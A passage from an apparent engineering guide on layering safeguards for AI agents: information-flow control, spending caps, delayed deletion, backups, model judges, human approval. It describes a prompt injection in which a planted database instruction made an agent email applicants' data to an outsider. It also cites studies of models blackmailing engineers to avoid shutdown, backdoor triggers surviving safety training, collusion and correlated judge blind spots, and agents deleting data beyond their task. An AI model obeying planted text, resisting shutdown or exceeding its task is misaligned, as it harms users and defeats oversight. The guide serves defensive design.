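The attacks that still got through CaMeL exploited a gap between agents. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applications from a database, a coordinator summarised them, and a third agent sent the message. All three ran CaMeL. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator pasted into its request to the third agent. That agent trusted the whole request, so it also emailed the applicants' details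 to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. After that, no attack succeeded, and the two strongest models' task completion rates fell by less than one further percentage point.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an analysis of how labels spread through groups of agents, finds that confining sensitive tools to particular agents can reduce the loss of useful work. For example, the maintenance agent could read tickets and logs while a second agent, which never sees them, handles deletions. But if the first agent writes the second one's instructions in free text, those instructions can carry a planted comment to the second agent.

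Tracking also takes time and computing. *Flowsh* (2026), which tracks data inside an agent's command line, adds 25% to the running time and uses 55% more tokens on one set of tasks, and adds 34% and 24% on another. Tracking can also cause label creep, where data become untrusted just because something untrusted was in the model's context. *Sightline* (2026) reduces this by estimating which inputs influenced an output and dropping the labels of the rest. A policy that used its labels blocked all 34 attack calls. However, the estimate can still drop a label that mattered, so the protection is statistical rather than guaranteed.

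All these designs trust something. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are safe, but *PACE* (2026) considers deployments where attackers write some of the descriptions that the planning model reads. Someone also has to decide which sources to trust. If the company marks its inventory as trusted, a wrong entry in it passes every check, because labels record where data came from, not whether the data is correct.

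Hiding data can contribute to mistakes. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions as untrusted. The model didn't request them, judged a payment suspicious because it was large, and changed the password. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, so the policy allowed the change.

### Spending limits, delayed deletion and backups

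Some safeguards limit the damage of a wrong action instead of trying to recognise it. A payment service can add up what the agent has sent today and refuse any payment that would take the total above a cap, whatever the reason for the payment. A cap of $500 a day for each recipient still lets an agent send $20,000 to forty new recipients, so there should also be a cap across all recipients. If ten agents share the work and each has its own cap, the company could lose ten times that amount in a day. The service should keep the count itself, because an agent may be able to reset a counter in its own program.

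Limits on the number of actions help less when a single action can cause the accident. A limit of one deletion a day would stop an agent from quickly deleting forty mislabelled databases, but the agent could still delete the production database.

With delayed deletion, the server disconnects the database immediately but keeps the data for a set period, such as seven days, so that the deletion can be reversed. This works whatever caused the deletion, provided that somebody notices the loss in time and knows how to undo it. Someone should notice the loss of a busy orders database within minutes, but an archive that accountants open once a year could be permanently deleted before anyone misses it. The delay also gives no protection if the agent's credential can shorten it or purge the data at once, or if the agent can delete by a route that the delay does not cover, as happened at PocketOS.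 Overwriting data may also bypass the delay, because it is not a deletion.

A backup protects against permanent loss only if whatever destroys the original cannot also destroy the copy. The safest arrangement is a separate backup account that can read from production but that no production credential can change. Companies often let production send out its own copies instead, using a credential that can also delete old ones. An agent that finds this credential can destroy both the original and its backups. Even separate accounts may share a provider, an administrator or an encryption key. If the only copy of the key is in production's secret store, losing the store makes the backup unreadable.

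Backups cannot undo a data leak, and restoring one loses whatever changed after it was made. Slow corruption is harder to deal with. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and an agent began writing wrong prices 40 days ago, every backup contains wrong prices.

### One deletion, step by step

Suppose the company installs all these safeguards. An engineer then promotes a test copy, orders-41, to production without moving it to the production account or changing its label. The agent later receives a routine ticket to free some disk space. It finds orders-41 among the test databases in the inventory and sends the tool service a request to delete it.

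The data-tracking check allows the call because the name came from the inventory, which the company trusts. It would have blocked the call if the name had come from a stranger's comment on the ticket.

Next, the rule gate queries orders-41, finds thousands of writes since this morning and blocks the deletion. But the gate would allow the deletion if last week's update had broken the query and a programmer had set the gate to allow calls when the query fails.

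The tool service forwards the request with its restricted credential. The provider finds orders-41 in the test account, where the agent may delete databases, and accepts the request. The limit of one deletion a day doesn't block it either, because this is the day's first. The sandbox only keeps the agent from reaching the provider by another route.

The provider disconnects orders-41 and starts the seven-day delay. Customers can no longer place orders, so an engineer soon looks for the cause and cancels the deletion. The company has an outage but does not lose its data.

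If nobody cancelled the deletion, the company would need a backup, which might not exist. Backup jobs often select databases by label, and one that did would skip orders-41 because it is still labelled "test". The engineer's one mistake would then have caused the inventory, the credential and the backup to fail. Backing up every database in both accounts costs more but means the backup no longer depends on the label.

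### A guard that may be perfect

Multiplying two layers' failure probabilities is unreliable because a difficult demand can defeat both. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed how to avoid this problem for one kind of pair. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too much for anyone to claim it is free of faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and is simple enough that an engineer might plausibly claim it has no design faults.

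Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p<sub>A</sub> be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. For B, Littlewood and Rushby use a different kind of number: p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains some fault that would ever make it fail. An accident requires both channels to fail, and B is either imperfect or perfect, so

P(both fail) = P(both fail and B is imperfect) + P(both fail and B is perfect)

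The last term is zero, because a perfect B never fails. For the other term, assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

The final step multiplies two probabilities, so it needs a form of independence, but one that is much easier to accept. Today's demand affects whether A fails, but it cannot change whether B contains a fault, because that depends on how B's developers did their work. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, picture this as drawing from two urns, one holding all the demands that might occur and the other all the programs that B's developers might have produced. The draw from one urn does not affect the draw from the other. The argument holds even if A and B fail on the same demands, because one of its assumptions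 is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

Suppose a model judge misses one dangerous deletion in ten, and there is a 1% chance that the rule gate behind it has a relevant fault. The probability that both fail is then at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per demand. With ten demands a year, the company should expect no more than 0.01 losses a year. This figure is an average of two cases. Most likely the gate has no relevant fault and the company never loses a database this way, but there is a 1% chance that the gate is faulty and may let one deletion through every year until somebody finds the fault. An attacker who always gets past the judge raises its miss probability, p<sub>A</sub>, to 1, which raises the bound to its maximum of 0.01 per demand.

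The bound holds for known values of p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub>, but nobody knows these values, and doubts about the two may be correlated. Suppose the company thinks recognising dangerous deletions is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, p<sub>A</sub> is 0.001 and p<sub>B</sub> is 0.01. If it is hard, they are 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying the average of p<sub>A</sub> by the average of p<sub>B</sub> gives about 0.005, but the average of the two products is 0.010, almost twice as much. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this correlation by estimating only three quantities. Later work removes the need to judge the correlation, but gives a more pessimistic bound.

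It is also hard to show that B is perfect, as opposed to very good. Zhao and colleagues found that, in the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests adds no confidence in perfection, because a program that hardly ever fails would produce the same results. They therefore ask only that B be quasi-perfect, with a failure probability below some tiny number ε. The bound becomes

ε × (1 − p<sub>B</sub>) + p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

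where p<sub>B</sub> is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. The first term gives A no credit, since B's rare failures might all fall on demands that A also misses. For a reactor that makes 100 demands on the channel in its lifetime, ε should be about 0.0001 to leave a 99% chance of no failure. The same value would suit the maintenance agent for ten years and would raise the bound in the example only from 0.001 to 0.0011.

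The argument works only if B is simple enough to verify. Evidence might include a precise specification, a proof that the program meets it, and tests without failures. A cloud provider's access-control system does not qualify, because it is very large and its customers cannot inspect it. Its operating record may justify a low failure probability, which would make it a good channel A. A fifty-line rule gate that permits deletions only from a fixed list is a more plausible B. Littlewood and Rushby also want very little machinery connecting the two channels, because a tool service that skips both checks would defeat both channels.

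Much of that simplicity comes from choosing a requirement that is easy to check. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace, which a conventional navigation system can verify however the AI flies. "Delete nothing outside this list" is a similar boundary. But the guard also needs the list to be correct. If the list wrongly includes orders-41, even flawless code will permit its deletion, so the list has to be perfect as well as the program. If people edit the list every week, each edit could introduce a fault, and last month's estimate of p<sub>B</sub> no longer applies.

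### What a fixed rule can enforce

Even a perfect guard enforces only the rule it is given, and some rules cannot be enforced by any guard of this kind. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) identifies them. Its example is an assistant that sends emails and pays bills under three policies: never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, never pay one recipient more than a set amount in a day, and send nothing after the user withdraws permission. A program can check the payment limit exactly by adding up payments, and the withdrawal rule by remembering that permission was withdrawn. It cannot check the email policy exactly, because whether a text contains personal data depends on what the text means.

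Ray considers a gate that decides on each action before it takes effect. The gate must stop every violation and never interfere with a compliant sequence of actions. Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy only if every violation becomes definite at a particular action and the gate has enough memory to recognise that point. A daily payment cap qualifies because the violation becomes definite at the payment that takes the total over the limit.

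A gate cannot enforce the rule "Every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation", because compliance depends on what happens after the payment. If the gate allows the payment, it cannot take it back, and if it blocks the payment, it may interrupt a sequence that would have complied. The same problem arises with a rule that somebody must test the backup after every deletion. The company can instead forbid any deletion unless a backup test has succeeded in the past day, or the server can delay the deletion until the test result arrives.

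Ray's theorem also assumes that the facts the gate receives are correct. If the policy refers to personal data, in practice a model judge has to report whether an email contains any. Putting a fixed rule around the judge does not make it more accurate. For any given information, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and wrongly blocked actions, and Ray shows that no wrapper or combination of judges using the same information can beat it.

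Checking the rules themselves also has a limit. A company might want a program that detects rules that can never block anything, perhaps because of a typing error. Ray proves that no program can do this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can trigger when a counter is at zero. A program can do it, though sometimes slowly, if counters only increase and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Rules restricted in this way still cover spending caps, withdrawn permission and "log in before access", so there is a good case for accepting the restriction.

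Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next, which the theorem does not account for. Ray ran 389 attack tasks with and without a gate that used a model judge. In 34 of them, the attack succeeded only without the gate, but in 5 it succeeded only with the gate, after the agent had acted differently. A fixed gate can have the same effect, and replaying recorded commands through it would not reveal this.

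By changing what its tools expose, a company can often replace a judgement about meaning with a check against a fixed rule. For example, the gate could block all email to anyone outside an approved list, rather than check each message for personal data. This would prevent leaks to outsiders but also block many harmless messages. For deletions, the tool could require a database number instead of accepting a script, and the provider could record a legal hold on data that the company must keep. Without that record, the gate cannot distinguish an abandoned test copy from a tax archive, because nobody has written to either for months. Some facts are never recorded, such as what someone meant by "clean up the old databases". Only a model or a person can judge whether a deletion fits that request, and either may get it wrong.

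## Decide how much credit prompts, training and model judges earn

Builders use system prompts, safety training and model judges where a fixed rule would not be enough, and all three depend on a trained model reading text correctly. A system prompt works only if the agent interprets it correctly and follows it. Safety training shapes how the agent responds to what it reads, and a model judge has to recognise danger in the text of a proposed action. Each can prevent a great deal of harm, but how much credit they should get depends on how often trained models fail in the same circumstances.

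### Seven alignment techniques and their failure modes

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI system behave as its developers intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether combining several of them provides defence in depth or whether they tend to fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai chose seven techniques. With human feedback, the developer trains a model towards the outputs that people prefer. With AI feedback, another model does some or all of the rating, using written principles. Weak-to-strong training trains a more capable model on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens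 or suppresses them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker models, trains a stronger model on the combined result, and repeats the process.

A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Dung and Mai consider seven:

- High cost: the technique costs so much, in money or performance, that developers do not use it.
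- Capability growth: the model becomes too capable for the technique, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: the model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- Collusion: several models work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes the model misbehave in many other areas.
- Hard evaluation: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
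- Bad generalisation: the model behaves well in training but dangerously in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique prone to that failure mode.

| | High cost | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
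| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical rows, so neither covers a failure mode that the other leaves open. Human feedback differs from them only in having no second model that could collude. All three require few extra resources because they fit the usual way of building a model, which is to train it on a huge body of text and then adjust its behaviour. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the least in common with these three, but both require a lot of extra resources.

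Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest can be more worth researching than a more reliable one. They suggest public funding for Scientist AI and iterated amplification, because private developers who fear falling behind are unlikely to pay for them. They consider Scientist AI the more tractable of the two. They also recommend work on combining debate with representation engineering. According to the table, at least one of these two techniques avoids each failure mode except bad generalisation. Combining techniques does not solve the problem of cost, however, because adding a cheap technique cannot make an expensive one affordable. Six of the seven techniques are prone to bad generalisation, so Dung and Mai rank it among the most pressing research problems.

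The entries are theoretical judgements, which Dung and Mai call exploratory and uncertain. They don't show how likely each condition is, so two techniques that share five failure modes might still rarely fail together. The table also disagrees with the text in places. Dung and Mai warn that models working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but the table has "no" for both. Changing both to "yes" would give the technique four failure modes instead of two. Dung and Mai do cite some experimental evidence that standard techniques fail together. In work by Hubinger and colleagues, human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, even in combination.

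The choice of techniques is a bigger limitation for a software agent. Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising additions to defence in depth because these work so differently from the techniques covered. Most of the covered techniques shape the model itself, and in the database example all such training belongs to one safeguard, the agent's own restraint. The analysis is a good reason not to count human feedback and AI feedback as two layers, but it gives no evidence on whether training and a rule gate fail together. It is more relevant to a model judge, because the judge's supplier has probably used much the same techniques as the agent's supplier.

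### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got the same legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

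These figures are only indirect evidence about judges. A judge can be wrong about a dangerous deletion only by allowing it, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. The important figure is how often both judges allow the same dangerous deletion.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of overlap for nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula that He and Yu use for the effective number of reviewers then gives

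9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones. With the same correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The effective number was 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

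Ambiguity explains little of the overlap. Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, and the judges were wrong about a third of the time, but the effective number was still only 2.67 on the pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed.

In the company's stack, unlike in a majority vote, one refusal blocks a deletion, so a mistake gets through only if every judge makes it. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 pairs, while the best judge alone was wrong on 282. Adding eight judges reduced the errors by a factor of about 5.5, less than the factor of 10 that process engineers allow for one ordinary alarm. The judges disagreed on 681 pairs, so stopping work at every disagreement would have stopped about two-thirds of it.

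A judge from another vendor seems to help only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Using a model of a different size didn't help much either, since GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of 0.44. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or adding randomness to the answers left the effective number almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

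Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why changing vendor can make so little difference. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that two checkers accept a false claim, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each miss one dangerous deletion in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of dangerous deletions. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both miss 4.5%, so adding the second judge reduces misses by a factor of about two instead of ten.

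Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on five datasets, using both the models' written answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. For individual pairs, it ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Judges that answer in text may behave differently, but a judge's accuracy on a company's own cases probably matters more than who made the judge.

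A judge is also more lenient towards models that resemble it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models' answers, including their mistakes, agree beyond the chance agreement expected from their accuracy. Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues observed a similar effect and explained that a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one.

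Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, today's best judges and agents may share more blind spots than these older results suggest. A capable judge still makes fewer mistakes overall, so this finding doesn't justify choosing a weak one. None of these studies used proposed tool calls, so Yang's tests of gates are more direct evidence of how well judges assess them.

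### Training lowers the number of demands

A model judge can at least run separately from the agent, whereas safety training works only through the agent's own behaviour. Recent experiments also show that training can work in one situation and not in another.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which a model can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations lowered that rate only to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values lowered it to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to 1%. Yet training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

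A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked as well on the test and better in a broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice generalised because it taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour.

They mainly blame the original problem on gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour used conversations without tools. That had been enough for chat but not for agents. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even though the model didn't need to use the tools. In one test, Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude, so a company that renames its agent could conceivably weaken the effect of this training.

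In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the researchers did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks.

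A company that deploys an agent usually cannot tell in advance how well the training will cover its own tasks. It doesn't have to if it treats training as a reduction in demands, because it can count from its log how often the trained agent attempts a dangerous deletion. Suppose a new model version reduces the attempts from ten a year to two. The company then uses two in the formula, with no separate factor for training. It should be cautious about claiming the whole improvement, since two attempts in one year are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 a year. The count also applies only to that model version and that kind of work, so the company needs a new count if the agent starts moving databases between servers as well as deleting test copies.

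The remaining attempts may also be harder to catch. Suppose the judge used to catch nine of the ten attempts, and the new version of the agent no longer makes eight of those nine. The judge still misses one of the two that remain, so its failure probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, and as many dangerous deletions get past it as before. The company therefore has to test the judge again whenever the agent's model changes.

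### What a model judge can catch

A model judge can look for harms that no fixed rule can describe, such as a trade secret in a support agent's reply to a customer. It can also apply a general instruction, such as "do not expose customer data", to a newly installed tool before anyone has written a rule for it.

Models are also cheap and fast enough to check every call. In the Anthropic-commissioned study, the judge stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A judge that prevents nine out of ten leaks is well worth having, even if the company cannot rely on it to prevent them all.

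Judges should have the greatest advantage where checking is easier than doing, which is why Dung and Mai include hard evaluation in their list. For example, recognising a password in an outgoing email is much easier than writing the email. But deciding whether a database is disposable requires the same knowledge whether a model is proposing the deletion or reviewing it, so a judge reviewing a deletion needs better evidence than the agent had.

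Judges that read the agent's written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves such a judge less to examine.

The company can find some of a judge's errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask a model about two opposite claims separately. For example, the company could ask whether any customers use a database, and then separately whether no customers use it. A judge that answers yes to both must be wrong about one. However, this check cannot detect a judge that answers no to the true claim and yes to the false one, because those answers are consistent with each other.

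### A rule for assigning credit

Credit for a plant's control system is capped at a factor of 10, and the same cap seems sensible for model judges because their suppliers may replace the underlying model without notice. OpenAI's reviewer exceeded that factor on one set of synthetic attacks, but those attacks were not drawn from any company's real accidents. The cap is a cautious convention, and a company that fixes the model version and tests it extensively on its own cases could argue for a lower failure probability.

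The table gives the lowest failure probability that the company should use in its calculation. A value of 1 means no credit.

| | Agent's mistake | Planted instruction | Agent's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and training, together | 1 | 0.1 if tests support it | 1 |
| All model judges, together | 0.1 if tests support it | 0.1 if tests support it and the planted text cannot reach them | 1 unless the tests include an agent trying to deceive them |

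All model judges count as one layer, whoever made them, until tests show how often they miss the same case. They get no credit against an accident caused by false evidence that they also rely on. They also get no credit if the agent can change their settings, or if calls go ahead when the judges don't answer.

To support an assumed miss rate of 0.1 with 95% confidence, the judge must catch 29 out of 29 realistic attempts, or 45 out of 46. If its measured miss rate is 17%, as it was for Anthropic's judge on overeager actions, the company should assume at least 0.17.

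In the database example, the agent mistakenly tries to delete the production database ten times a year. This count already includes the effect of the prompt and training, so they get a value of 1. The judge still relies on the inventory, and a wrong label causes one of the ten attempts. If tests support a value of 0.1 for the other nine, the number of attempts that get past the judge each year is

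9 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 1.9

If the surrounding program also gives the judge the number of recent writes to each database, and tests show that the judge uses this information well, the value of 0.1 can apply to all ten attempts. One attempt a year would then get past the judge. Adding a second judge from another supplier would not change this estimate until the company has tested the two together. If their errors were as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, about 0.45 attempts a year would get past both, compared with 0.1 if their errors were independent.

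If the one judge misses one attempted deletion a year, the rule gate and the human approver together must let through no more than one in 1,000 of these missed deletions for the company to meet its target of one loss in 1,000 years.

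## Decide how much credit human approval earns

Process engineers normally credit an operator's response to an alarm with a failure probability of 0.1. The company wants to use the same value for the engineer who approves its agent's tool calls, so it has to check whether the approver meets the conditions that justify it.

### When an operator's response counts

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain these conditions. The alarm and the operator, like any layer, must be independent of whatever started the sequence. An operator who made the original mistake doesn't qualify, because whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, would probably still be present when the alarm sounds.

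The operator also needs enough time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it before the accident becomes unavoidable. Bridges and colleagues usually allow ten minutes for the decision alone, or five if the process is simple and the operator has a written guide. Purdue University's course material specifies about 20 minutes in total and an alarm at a post that is always staffed. The ten-minute figure comes from Swain's 1983 study of nuclear control rooms, which suggests that operators have a 90% chance of diagnosing a problem correctly in ten minutes and a 99% chance in forty.

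A response that requires the operator to diagnose a new kind of fault earns no credit. Plant staff therefore write a guide for each alarm and train everyone who might be on duty, including holiday cover.

Claiming credit for a human response also requires testing it. Three companies tested responses to twelve alarms by handing operators a card that described the alarm and timing what they did. All 98 drills succeeded, with average times between two and seven minutes against limits of ten to thirty minutes. That record alone would support a failure probability of about 0.03, but the card guaranteed that the operator noticed the alarm, and Bridges and colleagues claim no better than 0.1. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets the same limit, applying the stricter standard for safety systems to alarms credited with reducing risk by more than a factor of 10. Bridges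 and colleagues report that most companies they deal with have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms.

### How an approver's job differs

| | Operator answering an alarm | Engineer approving tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Rare, and often means that something is wrong | Frequent, and nearly always harmless |
| Source of information | A sensor separate from the failed one | Often only the agent's command and explanation |
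| Time | Minutes | Unlimited, if the program holds the call |
| Action | Written steps for that alarm | Approve or reject, often without written criteria |
| Drill | A simulated alarm | A planted dangerous request |

An approver has more time to decide than an operator responding to a tank overflow alarm, because the command doesn't run until someone approves it. People seldom use the extra time, though. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant. Those who had to approve all 18 of its actions took an average of 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. About a third of them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which the task didn't call for.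 Nothing real was at stake, so people may be more careful with their own files.

The approver is not independent if the request contains only the agent's account, because an agent that has mistaken orders-41 for a disposable copy will describe it as one. An attacker can also target the approver. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries or wear the approver out with requests.

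Seeing the exact command may not help the user, since a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine whatever the script contains. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and 31 involved prompts that did not show what the command would do to the files. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They recommend that requests show more clearly what the consequences of an action are and whether it can be reversed.

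Once the approval page shows the cloud provider's records, a short written rule such as "reject if any application is connected" can replace an open-ended diagnosis with a check that the approver can practise. The approver should not be the engineer who promoted orders-41 and forgot to change its label. A second approver from the same team adds no credit, because a work group counts only once in a scenario.

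### What developers do with permission prompts

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post, and 97% according to its August 2026 announcement. A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do object when asked what the agent should do next.

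Anthropic's tester study is better evidence of carelessness, because it measured responses only to clearly dangerous commands. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers failed to block about 83% early on. So sending people fewer requests of the same kind would not be enough to justify a failure probability of 0.1.

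Many users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Process engineers would treat a prompt that has been turned off like a disabled alarm and give it no credit. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as a lasting preference.

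Reviewing code carefully doesn't seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without looking closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users hear of more incidents.

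Anthropic replaced most of the prompts with its model judge. The program returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4% of those with the judge. Users chose their own mode and another model graded the harm, so the judge may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

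### Automation complacency

People became careless about reliable machines long before language models. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review as finding that complacency and over-reliance on automated advice are both problems of attention, and that people skip their own checks most when they are busy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it.

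An approver who sees "the judge found no risk" beside a request could easily make the second error. *Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that people rely less on a machine's recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. The company can therefore hide the judge's verdict until the engineer has answered. Rejecting a request should take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

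### An illustrative calculation

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. The calculation below adapts this model, and all its numbers are illustrative. It starts at 90% instead of 100%, to match the usual credit for an operator, and sets the capacity at 12 requests an hour, or five minutes each. The chance of catching a dangerous command that arrives as request number k in the hour is then

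r(k) = max(0.2, 0.9 − 0.02 × max(0, k − 12))

Assume that the reviewer starts every hour fresh, and that the dangerous command is equally likely to be any of that hour's requests.

| Requests per hour | Time for each | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 minutes | 10% |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 21% |
| 60 | 1 minute | 46% |
| 120 | 30 seconds | 63% |

Nobody has fitted this curve to real reviewers, and Anthropic's testers did much worse even at the start. Reducing the number of requests also did not help in Yan's experiment. When a model cut them from 18 to 10 but still showed participants every action that exceeded the task, they blocked 53.9% of those actions, compared with 59.6% for people who saw all 18. But the session may have been too short for fatigue to matter.

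Process engineers have a formula with a similar effect. Bridges and colleagues estimate an operator's error rate, with all other conditions normal, as

0.0008 × [(250 / n)^0.6 + 0.4 × (n / 1000)²]

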